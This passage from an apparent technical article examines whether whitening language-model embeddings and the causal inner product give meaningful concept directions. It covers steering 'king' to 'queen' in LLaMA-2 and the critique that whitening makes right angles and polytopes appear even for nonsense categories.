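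Comparisons with human judgements are more informative. On WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, whitening raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and the ratings from 0.26 to 0.62, but lowered word2vec's slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. BERT's correlation rose on word pairs but fell from 0.63 to 0.58 on a sentence-similarity benchmark. Ono and colleagues also ran ten tests of social associations, such as between names and pleasant words, on each model. As with the toy vectors, whitening had effects in both directions, with 12 of the 70 results losing statistical significance and 10 gaining it.

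Recent models differ widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

Word frequency partly explains anisotropy. Mu and Viswanath found that the top components of word vectors encode how common a word is more than what it means. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings during training in two language model families, Pythia and SmolLM2. Frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) links anisotropy to how Adam, a widely used training algorithm, handles very unequal word frequencies, and reports better embeddings with a modified version of Adam.

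Anisotropy is not merely a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite work that traces it to the attention mechanism, and other work showing that a perfectly even spread can be incompatible with clusters of vectors. If related words form clusters, some of the uneven spread reflects meaning.

The directions with the smallest singular values also carry information about token frequency. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) constructed a vector for the "average" token in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. They then removed one direction of the unembedding matrix at a time and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The scores changed most when they removed directions with the largest or smallest singular values. Whitening shrinks the largest directions but magnifies the smallest. Wu and colleagues filtered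 out both groups and kept the middle, which improved their text embeddings by up to 14.1% on a standard benchmark.

### Choices that change the result

Two researchers can both report that they whitened a model's vectors and still get different angles, because they estimated Σ differently.

Whitening methods may differ in whether they centre the vectors by subtracting the mean μ. Without centring, the matrix used for whitening is the second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance Σ plus μμᵀ and so treats a large mean as variance. If the covariance is the identity and the mean is (3, 0), this matrix is diag(10, 1). Whitening with it shrinks the first coordinate by a factor of about 3.2, although the vectors vary equally in both directions. Park and colleagues define their inner product with the centred covariance. Acharya and colleagues mostly use the uncentred matrix and report that centring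 leaves their main finding about concept directions unchanged.

The weight of each token can matter more. An ordinary covariance over the vocabulary counts every token once, but Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that "the" is about a million times as common in English as "isotropy". Most of a vocabulary consists of rare words, so the unweighted mean and covariance mainly describe those. Yokoi and colleagues weight each word by its frequency p(w) instead:

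μ = Σ p(w)·w and Cov = Σ p(w)·(w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ

Here Σ denotes summation and w is a word's vector. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, GloVe vectors scored 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with unweighted whitening and 66.9 with weighted whitening. For word2vec, unweighted whitening slightly lowered the score, from 57.0 to 56.0, while weighted whitening raised it to 66.5. Weighted whitening made better sentence vectors in these experiments, but it may not give better concept directions.

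A third choice is whether to use the covariance of the vocabulary or of activations. Each occurrence of a word adds a vector to a collection of activations, so ordinary whitening already weights words by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues tested this on BERT, which scored 63.8 without whitening and 64.9 with it. When they cancelled the frequency weighting, whitening lowered the score to 60.5.

The covariance of the unembedding vectors, Σ, and the covariance of the context embeddings also belong to different spaces. A change of coordinates that multiplies unembedding vectors by A multiplies context embeddings by the inverse transpose of A, so λᵀΣλ′ stays the same for any two context embeddings λ and λ′. Whitening context embeddings with Σ⁻¹ therefore makes their inner products depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Whitening them with their own covariance avoids this, but that covariance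 has to be estimated from a corpus, and with 4,096 coordinates it has an inverse only if the corpus supplies at least 4,097 vectors.

Most researchers add a small regularisation term ε to every eigenvalue λ, so that whitening divides by √(λ + ε). Ono and colleagues use ε = 0.001 to stop near-zero eigenvalues from producing huge numbers. Directions with variance far above ε are whitened almost fully, while those with variance far below it are all multiplied by about 1/√ε and stay small. In the diag(9, 1) example, ε = 1 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1) a cosine of 0.29, between the original 0.8 and the fully whitened 0. The same ε has less effect on longer vectors, because multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), a paper on image recognition, mentions dropping the smallest components instead, because they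 may be noise.

### How much whitening magnifies the smallest directions

The condition number of a covariance matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Acharya and colleagues measured it for the unembedding matrices of 18 models and found values from about 2,600 for Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 for Mistral-7B. Whitening divides the component along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it magnifies the direction with the least variance relative to the one with the most by the square root of the condition number. That factor is about 51 for Qwen3-0.6B and 533 for Mistral-7B.

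Suppose the covariance matrix is diag(10,000, 1), whose condition number of 10,000 is well within this range. If the true concept direction is (10, 0) and a researcher estimates it as (10, 0.1), the estimate is off by about half a degree. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 100, so the estimate becomes (0.1, 0.1), which is 45 degrees from the true direction.

This example assumes that the error is not smaller in directions with less variance. If the error in each direction is proportional to the standard deviation there, whitening makes it equally large in every direction. No single low-variance direction then has more error than any other direction, but the errors add up over thousands of low-variance directions. Underestimating an eigenvalue adds to the problem. If the estimate is a quarter of the true variance, whitening stretches that direction twice as much as it should.

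The condition number also describes only the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In eight of the models, the top tenth of directions held 26–40% of the variance and the bottom tenth 1.5–2.6%. Average variance was therefore 10 to 25 times higher in the top tenth, so whitening would magnify the bottom tenth only about three to five times as much as the top tenth. The largest eigenvalue may partly reflect the mean, because Acharya and colleagues did not centre the vectors. The extreme magnification applies to a few directions, so a modest regularisation term can limit it without undoing most of the whitening.

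### What the length of a whitened vector measures

After whitening, every direction has variance 1 and contributes equally to the average squared length, so any k of the d directions contribute k/d of it. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) studied this effect in six encoders, which are networks that turn images, or images and captions, into vectors. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the 95 leading directions out of 768 accounted for 66% of the squared length of the image vectors before whitening and 12% afterwards. Across the encoders and input types compared, the leading directions' share fell from 66–69% to 9–27%.

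Other researchers had used the squared length of a whitened vector to measure how improbable an input is, which would be correct if the vectors followed a Gaussian distribution. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that they do not. A threshold that should flag 1% of inputs under the Gaussian assumption flagged 31% of images. The length doesn't give an input's probability, but it is still useful for ranking inputs by how atypical they are. Its correlation with an image's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours averaged 0.80.

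The k/d arithmetic also holds for language models. Whitening with the centred covariance and no regularisation raises the bottom tenth of directions from about 2% of the variance to exactly 10%. The link to atypicality was observed in image and image-text encoders and might not carry over to language models. Yokoi and colleagues found something similar for word vectors. Among the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, rarer words had longer vectors after frequency-weighted whitening, but not after unweighted whitening.

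## Why would anyone whiten the unembedding matrix?

Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding matrix to turn a direction found from word pairs into a vector that steers the model, and to make a right angle between two concept directions mean that the concepts can vary independently. In their paper, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, they derive the inverse covariance matrix from a definition of independent concepts and an assumption about the vocabulary, though the derivation leaves one choice open.

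### What training leaves undetermined

In the toy model, we changed the coordinates of words and contexts without changing any probability. Park and colleagues write the general form of this change as

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed vector. The shift β adds the same amount to the score of every token, which doesn't change the softmax. The origin of the unembedding space is therefore as arbitrary as its angles, and Park and colleagues work only with differences between unembedding vectors.

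If two models give identical next-token probabilities, their vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, provided two conditions hold. The models must have the same number of dimensions, and in both models the context embeddings and the differences between unembedding vectors must each span the whole space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof of this result and extends it to models with different numbers of dimensions, where the match holds only between certain subspaces.

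They also show that, under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. The simplest example is parallel differences. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", the two differences stay parallel after both are multiplied by A. So the choice of coordinates changes the angle between two concept directions, but not whether a concept has a direction. Giving that angle a meaning requires a principle from outside the training objective.

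### Which concepts should be orthogonal

Park and colleagues based their principle on what words mean. They treat a concept W as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. For the concept male to female, W is 0 if the word is "king" and 1 if it is "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if a suitable word exists for every combination of their values, so that each can change while the other stays fixed. Male to female and English to French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not, because changing both would require a word that is French and Russian at once.

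Causal separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible, not on how often they occur. If French texts were mostly about men, language and gender would be correlated in the training data but still causally separable.

A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. If γ_W and γ_Z are the directions of two such concepts in the unembedding space, and M is the matrix of the inner product, then

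γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0.

This would be a mere convention if nothing else followed from it. What makes it useful is its connection to steering.

### From a probe to a steering vector

The theory starts from an idealised concept direction. For every counterfactual pair of words y₀ and y₁, such as "king" and "queen", it assumes that

γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αγ_W, with α > 0.

The number α can differ between pairs, but the direction can't. Substituting this into the formula for log-odds from the first section gives

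log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = αλ(x)·γ_W.

Park and colleagues prove that γ_W acts as a linear probe. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are a linear function of the context embedding, with γ_W as the weights. Unlike a probe trained on texts, γ_W does not pick up correlated concepts, as long as the word pairs differ only in the concept of interest.

Steering requires a vector in the other space, because the researcher adds it to a context embedding. Park and colleagues define this vector, λ_W, through pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts should give different probabilities for W but leave every causally separable concept Z as it was. They prove that λ_W then satisfies

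λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

Now add cλ_W to a context embedding, where c is the strength of the intervention. For two words that differ only in Z, the log-odds become

α(λ(x) + cλ_W)·γ_Z = αλ(x)·γ_Z,

which is what they were before. For two words that differ only in W, the log-odds rise in proportion to c. This is the steering theorem, and within the idealised theory it rules out off-target effects on the odds between such words.

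The difficulty is finding λ_W. Contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to write, while word pairs are easy to collect. A causal inner product solves this problem because it converts one direction into the other:

λ_W = Mγ_W, up to a positive scale factor.

Mγ_W meets both conditions for a steering vector. Its dot product with γ_W is γ_WᵀMγ_W, which is positive because it is a squared length. Its dot product with γ_Z is γ_ZᵀMγ_W, which is zero by the definition of a causal inner product. To ensure that no other direction meets both conditions, Park and colleagues assume that, in a space with d dimensions, there are d − 1 concepts separable from W whose directions form a basis together with γ_W. For LLaMA-2 7B, that means 4,095 other concepts, far more than anyone has catalogued.

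### Where the inverse covariance comes from

In principle, one could find a large number of concept directions and solve for the M that makes the causally separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they derive M from the statistics of the vocabulary. Suppose we draw a token uniformly at random. Knowing that it is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They formalize this by assuming that if W and Z are causally separable, then λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent, where γ is the vector of a random token. The proof only requires the two to be uncorrelated.

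Let G be a matrix whose columns are the directions of d concepts that are causally separable from each other. Assume these directions form a basis, and scale each to length one under M. The derivation has three steps.

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length one under M, so GᵀMG = I. Rearranging gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering vectors are the columns of MG. By the assumption about the vocabulary, their products with a random token are uncorrelated, so (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Call it D⁻¹.
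3. By the first step, MG = G⁻ᵀ. Substituting this into the second step and inverting both sides gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

If D is the identity matrix, the last equation becomes Cov(γ)⁻¹ = (GGᵀ)⁻¹, which is M. The causal inner product is then

γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′,

the inner product that one gets by whitening the unembedding vectors and taking the dot product.

But the argument does not require D to be the identity. A symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and orthogonality fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them, leaving d undetermined. Park and colleagues acknowledge having no principle for choosing D. Each diagonal entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept across the vocabulary, so setting D = I treats all the basis concepts as equally variable.

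The equation in the third step makes the basis concepts' directions orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ for any diagonal D, so choosing D = I is harmless for them. The choice matters for directions that mix several basis concepts. In the original toy coordinates, the identity matrix and diag(1, 4) are both causal inner products, and both make gender and language orthogonal. The change from "king" to "reine" is (2, 2) and the change from "queen" to "roi" is (2, −2). Their cosine is 0 under the identity matrix but −0.6 under diag(1, 4). Researchers who interpret the size of a nonzero cosine between related concepts are therefore relying on D = I as well as on the theory.

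### The formula at work in the toy model

The second version of the toy model shows what the formula is for. There the gender difference was (2, 2) and the language difference was (2, 0), and steering with the gender difference also made French more likely. With all four tokens in the vocabulary, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov(γ) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

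Multiplying (2, 2) by the inverse gives (0, 2). Adding this vector to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from 1 to 5 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" at −1, as in the original coordinates.

The result depends on the assumption about the vocabulary. If we remove "reine", the only French word left is masculine, so language and gender are correlated across the tokens. The formula then turns the gender difference (0, 2) into (1.5, 3) in the original coordinates. Steering with that vector raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" half as much as it raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The concepts are as separable as before, since "reine" is still a French word, but the remaining tokens no longer reflect that.

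This is also why Park and colleagues count every token once. They note that separable concepts may well be correlated in running text for reasons unrelated to whether they can vary independently. The frequency weighting that improved Yokoi and colleagues' sentence vectors would reintroduce those correlations.

We can add this product to a context embedding without mixing up the two spaces, even though multiplying a mean difference by an inverse covariance gave a good classifier but a poor steering vector in the sentiment example. The covariance and mean difference in that example came from activations, so their product was a filter for activations, whereas here both come from unembedding vectors and the product is a filter for unembedding vectors. A context embedding is also used as a filter for unembedding vectors, since the model multiplies it with every unembedding vector to get the scores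 for the softmax.

### What LLaMA-2 showed

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product between all 27 of their concept directions in LLaMA-2 7B. Most of the 351 pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed blocks along the diagonal of their heatmap because they had listed similar concepts together, with ten verb-form concepts first and four language pairs last. Some of the overlap outside the blocks also made sense. The direction for capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

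The language block is a useful check because its pattern can be predicted. If the languages were all equally far apart, English to French and French to German would have a cosine of −0.5, since one ends where the other begins. English to French and German to Spanish would have a cosine of 0. Under the causal inner product, English to French showed this pattern, overlapping strongly with the two pairs that share French and hardly at all with German to Spanish. Under the ordinary dot product, it had little overlap with any of the three. The dot product also made the direction from frequent to infrequent words similar to many concepts that should be separable from it.

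Even so, the dot product worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where it made most separable concepts roughly orthogonal. It failed on Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin may carry meaning in Gemma, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated the analysis for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve similar languages. The researchers concede that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they put more weight on the exceptions. These exceptions also affected how the directions separated text. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the direction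 from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French passages from Spanish ones.

Park and colleagues also tested the assumption about the vocabulary. They computed λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ for all 32,000 tokens and plotted one against the other. The values were uncorrelated for gender and English to French, and correlated for two verb-form concepts that are not separable. However, this is less of a test than it seems. They had computed the steering vectors as λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, and with that formula the covariance of the two numbers is

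λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z.

The right-hand side is the heatmap entry for W and Z, so the heatmap shows the orthogonality result in another form and can't independently confirm the assumption.

The earlier probe experiment, in which the French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, does use new data. It supports the claim that an unembedding direction works as a probe, but it provides little evidence about whitening, because the probe theorem uses the plain dot product between the two spaces and does not depend on M.

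### Steering "king" to "queen"

For the steering experiment, Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 15 contexts in which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". They added a concept's steering vector to the context embedding, at strengths from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" instead, with almost no effect on "queen" over "king". The French-to-Spanish vector changed neither much.

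These results follow from the unembedding matrix alone. Adding cλ_W changes the log-odds between two words by cλ_W·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), which does not depend on the context, so the change is the same in all 15 contexts. It equals c times the causal inner product of the concept direction with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. The experiment confirms that "King" minus "king" is nearly orthogonal to the gender direction, which is the same kind of fact the heatmap shows.

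The ranking of the whole vocabulary depends on the context, and Park and colleagues give three examples. The table shows the most likely next word at each strength.

| Context | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

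The token "em" begins words such as "emperor". In the first context, "king" dropped out of the five most likely words at a strength of 0.3. In the third, "queen" never came first, but the words that did were feminine. "Her" cannot follow "usually a" in a normal sentence, so the intervention changed the gender but made the grammar worse.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) later criticised this way of measuring success, because the log-odds of "King" over "king" can stay constant while the probabilities of both words change. Marinov and colleagues similarly found that their steering vectors shifted the log-odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over what the models wrote.

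### Why ordinary angles often work anyway

If the training objective does not determine the inner product, the success of the dot product on LLaMA-2 needs an explanation. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that it comes from the training algorithm. The objective is the same for every choice of A, but the step that gradient descent takes generally depends on the coordinates, so it can favour some of the equivalent solutions over others.

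They study a simplified world in which each token corresponds to one combination of binary concepts. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. If a text fixes the gender as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax output can only approach zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king".

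Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem and replace the usual loss with a simpler exponential one. They prove that when the context embeddings are held fixed, gradient descent turns the differences between all of a concept's word pairs towards a single direction. If the context embeddings are also trained, and all the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length, the difference between the contexts converges to the same direction. The probe and the steering vector then point the same way without whitening.

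A separate argument explains why the word directions of unrelated concepts should be orthogonal. Suppose two concepts are unrelated, so that fixing the first in the text should not change the odds of the second. If a model has learned the correct odds, fixing the first concept must shift the context embedding in a direction orthogonal to the word difference for the second. If context directions and word directions coincide, the two concepts' word directions are therefore orthogonal.

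In simulations with three to seven concepts, the word differences for one concept had average cosines of at least 0.97 with each other and with the matching context differences. But the directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors grow long to make the dot products for matching concepts large, while those for different concepts stay small, so the cosines between different concepts move towards zero. If real models behave the same way, a right angle under the dot product is poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

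For LLaMA-2, they compared word directions with average differences between translated book passages. The French–Spanish passage difference was closer to the matching word direction than to most of the others, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. They list reasons the conditions might fail in real models, such as a single token standing for several combinations of concepts.

LLaMA-2 is also an easy case for the dot product. Nguyen and Leng examined the centred token matrix of two LLaMA-2 chat models and found that the singular values, excluding the top and bottom 1%, lay in a narrow range. Whitening therefore rescales most directions by similar factors and changes most angles little. They report that concept directions were almost the same with and without whitening, but a close match was likely anyway because whitening in their method only affects how much weight each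 example gets.

Gemma-2B is therefore the more informative of the two models that Park and colleagues tested, and whitening made a clear difference there. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also supports whitening. Without it, a sparse autoencoder trained on the unembedding matrix learned completely different features, which had no coherent meaning. The evidence consists of example words and their features, so it depends on the reader's judgement. The effect is plausible, however, because an autoencoder minimises squared error, and high-variance directions contribute most to that error unless the matrix is whitened first.

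The two theories are compatible. Jiang and colleagues describe a tendency of gradient descent that can make the dot product behave like a causal inner product, while Park and colleagues offer a correction for models in which it doesn't. In the derivation, the dot product is a causal inner product only if the directions of the separable basis concepts are eigenvectors of Cov(γ). Almost any set of orthogonal directions will do when the eigenvalues are nearly equal, but meeting this condition would be a coincidence when the eigenvalues are far apart.

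### Limits and extensions

The theory covers only concepts that have two values and that single tokens can express. The second restriction excludes most words. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for most of the models examined, less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary database were single tokens.

Three extensions relax these restrictions. Valois and colleagues represent a word as the ordered sequence of its tokens' unembedding vectors, which they call a frame, and average the frames of related words to get a concept. They keep the whitened inner product. Nguyen and Leng estimate directions from activations by maximum likelihood, which does not require single-token words. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute, such as "can fly", a direction and a threshold. A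 concept such as "bird" is then the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds, which yields a lattice of broader and narrower concepts.

The restriction to the last layer is harder to remove. Every proof relies on the model multiplying λ(x) directly with the unembedding vectors. A residual-stream vector from an earlier layer first passes through more nonlinear attention layers and perceptrons, so the proofs don't support using Cov(γ)⁻¹ there. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future research, although researchers often steer models at those layers.

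## Is orthogonality after whitening a fact about the model or about the method?

Orthogonality after whitening is mostly a fact about the method. Whitening a large vocabulary makes almost every pair of word vectors nearly orthogonal, even if the vectors are random. A right angle between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concepts as independent. Angles clearly different from 90 degrees are more informative, as are directions that also work for words not used to find them. Researchers have debated this mainly for hierarchies of concepts, such as animal, mammal and dog.

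### From pairs of words to categories

The pair "king" and "queen" isolates the concept of gender, but no pair of words isolates the concept of being an animal, because "animal" has no natural opposite. The causal inner product makes concepts that can vary independently orthogonal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends its theory to concepts defined by a list of words. The list for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another if its list is contained in the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

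They whiten the unembedding vectors first, so that the same vector can both read a concept and steer it. Write g(y) for the whitened vector of token y, and ℓ for the vector of a concept. Adding ℓ_animal to a context embedding should make animal words more likely. It should not favour "dog" over "cat" or mammals over birds, because then it would represent a mixture of concepts. All animal words therefore need the same dot product with ℓ_animal, and all other words need the same lower one. With a suitable origin and a suitable length for ℓ_animal, the condition becomes

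ℓ_animal·g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise.

The direction from male to female had no natural length, but ℓ_animal has one, so it makes sense to add and subtract vectors of this kind. Park and colleagues prove that

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals, and adding ℓ_animal must not affect the choice between them. For example, suppose "dog", "parrot" and "rose" have the whitened vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then ℓ_animal = (½, ½, 0) meets the condition, because its dot product with both "dog" and "parrot" equals its squared length, ½. If ℓ_mammal is (1, 0, 0), the difference is (½, −½, 0), which is orthogonal to ℓ_animal.

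A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented as a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the values' vectors. Four values usually give a tetrahedron. The theory also implies that a sparse autoencoder may not separate "animal" from "mammal" well, because their vectors overlap. Park and colleagues suggest looking for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" instead.

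### The tests on Gemma

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 single-token words. The single-token requirement excludes most names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, who belongs under "baseball player" but whose name is more than one token. That paper instead fits a linear map from the narrower concept's vector at an earlier layer to the broader concept's vector at a later one.

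To estimate a concept's vector, Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

u ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹E(g_w) and ℓ_w = (u·E(g_w))u, with u of length one.

Here g_w is the whitened vector of a random word from the list for concept w. The formula gives a direction along which the vectors of these words have a high average and a small spread.

Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 means that a word fully has the concept, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was near 0, as the theorem requires. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. When they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the parent–child cosines were not close to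 0.

### Nonsense categories give the same pictures

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues call the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", an objection they first raised in 2024. They reran Park and colleagues' code with lists of emotion words and with nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. They also replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. Each time, the plots showed the same right angles and polytopes.

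After whitening, tokens in Gemma's space have an average squared length of 2,048, and random tokens are nearly orthogonal. The average of 100 random tokens therefore has a length of about √(2048/100) ≈ 4.5. Because each of the 100 tokens contributed to that average, its component along the average is also about 4.5. For all other tokens, the component averages about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 tokens therefore form a distinct cluster in the plot, even though they have nothing in common except being on the same list. Three such lists give three clusters, which form a triangle.

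Park and colleagues' plots of animals have this weakness, because they used the same words to find the vectors and to draw the plots. Their steering test has it too. In that test, they added a vector of length one to the context embedding and measured how the log-odds between words changed. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the change across word pairs.

| Steering vector | Change between its two categories | Change between two subordinate categories |
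|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The small changes in the last column could occur without precise steering. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so a vector of length one that has nothing to do with two words changes their log-odds by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4. The large changes could also come from the method, since two nonsense lists of 50 words each would give a change of about √(2 × 2048/50) ≈ 9. Longer lists would give a smaller change, and the lists for plants and animals are probably much longer than 50 words, so part of the 5.1 may reflect what the words mean. Measuring the change on words left out of the estimate would show whether it does.

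The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Four vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron, because any four points do unless they lie in one plane. The theory also makes the stricter prediction that each category's words gather at its corner, but the calculation above shows that nonsense words also gather at a corner if they were used to place it.

### An example with six tokens

Golechha and colleagues make the argument exact with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The names are arbitrary, and the six original vectors can be any linearly independent set.

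Suppose first that we whiten without centring and put the six tokens' whitened vectors in the rows of a matrix Z. Whitening ensures that ZᵀZ = 6I, and since Z is square, ZZᵀ = 6I too. The entries of ZZᵀ are the inner products between the tokens' vectors, so all six vectors are exactly orthogonal and equally long. For convenience, we rescale them to length one.

Golechha and colleagues define the vector for "blegg" as a + b + c and the vector for "lant" as a. They conclude that "blegg" is orthogonal to "lant minus blegg", but with these vectors the inner product is 1 − 3 = −2. The vector for "blegg" has the wrong length. If it is instead the average, (a + b + c)/3, the inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The average also meets Park and colleagues' condition on length, which the sum does not. With either vector, both "blegg" and "blegg minus rube" are orthogonal to "lant minus nant". With this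 correction, the made-up hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly.

Park and colleagues centre the vectors before whitening. In the example, the six centred vectors sum to zero and so span at most five dimensions, which means whitening has to take place in a five-dimensional subspace. The inner products between tokens are then the entries of 6I − J, where J is a matrix of ones. Every token has squared length 5, and any two tokens have inner product −1 and cosine −1/5, so the tokens form a regular simplex, the five-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. The average of a, b and c has squared length (3 × 5 − 6)/9 = 1, and its inner product with a is (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, so "blegg" is still exactly orthogonal to "lant minus blegg".

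The model has learned nothing about either category, but centring still changes the vectors for "blegg" and "rube" from orthogonal to exactly opposite. Centring makes the six token vectors average to zero, which gives the two category vectors a cosine of −1.

### The baseline for a real vocabulary

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its tokens can't all be orthogonal. But whitening still fixes how far they are from orthogonal on average. Let Z contain k whitened vectors with n coordinates each, so that ZᵀZ = kI. The sum of the squared inner products over all pairs, counting each token's pair with itself, is

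Σ (zᵢ·zⱼ)² = tr(ZZᵀZZᵀ) = tr(ZᵀZZᵀZ) = k²n.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result depends only on the vocabulary size and the number of dimensions, so training cannot change it.

To turn this into cosines, note that the squared lengths sum to tr(ZᵀZ) = kn, so their average is n. Suppose that all tokens have about this squared length. The k pairs of a token with itself then contribute kn² to the sum, which leaves k²n − kn² for the other k(k − 1) pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs, and by n² to convert squared inner products to squared cosines, gives

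average cos² = (k − n)/(n(k − 1)) ≈ (1 − n/k)/n.

This formula agrees with the six-token example, giving 0 for six dimensions and 1/25, the square of −1/5, for five. For Gemma-2B, with k = 256,000 tokens and n = 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. For LLaMA-2 7B, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.015.

No set of k equally long vectors in n dimensions can have a smaller average squared cosine, so by this measure whitening spreads the token vectors as evenly as possible. If the vectors differ in length, the formula gives an upper limit on a weighted average that weights each pair by the product of its two squared lengths. Long vectors then dominate that average, and cosines between short ones can be larger.

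However, the constraint applies only to the total of the squared cosines, so individual cosines can still reflect meaning. For a token whose vector has typical length in Gemma, the squared cosines with the whole vocabulary add up to k/n = 125, including 1 for the token itself. Suppose "dog" had a cosine of 0.5 with 100 related words. Those words would account for 25 of the 125, and the typical cosine with all the other words would fall only from 0.022 to 0.020. A model could therefore have clusters of related words even if almost every pair of words was nearly orthogonal.

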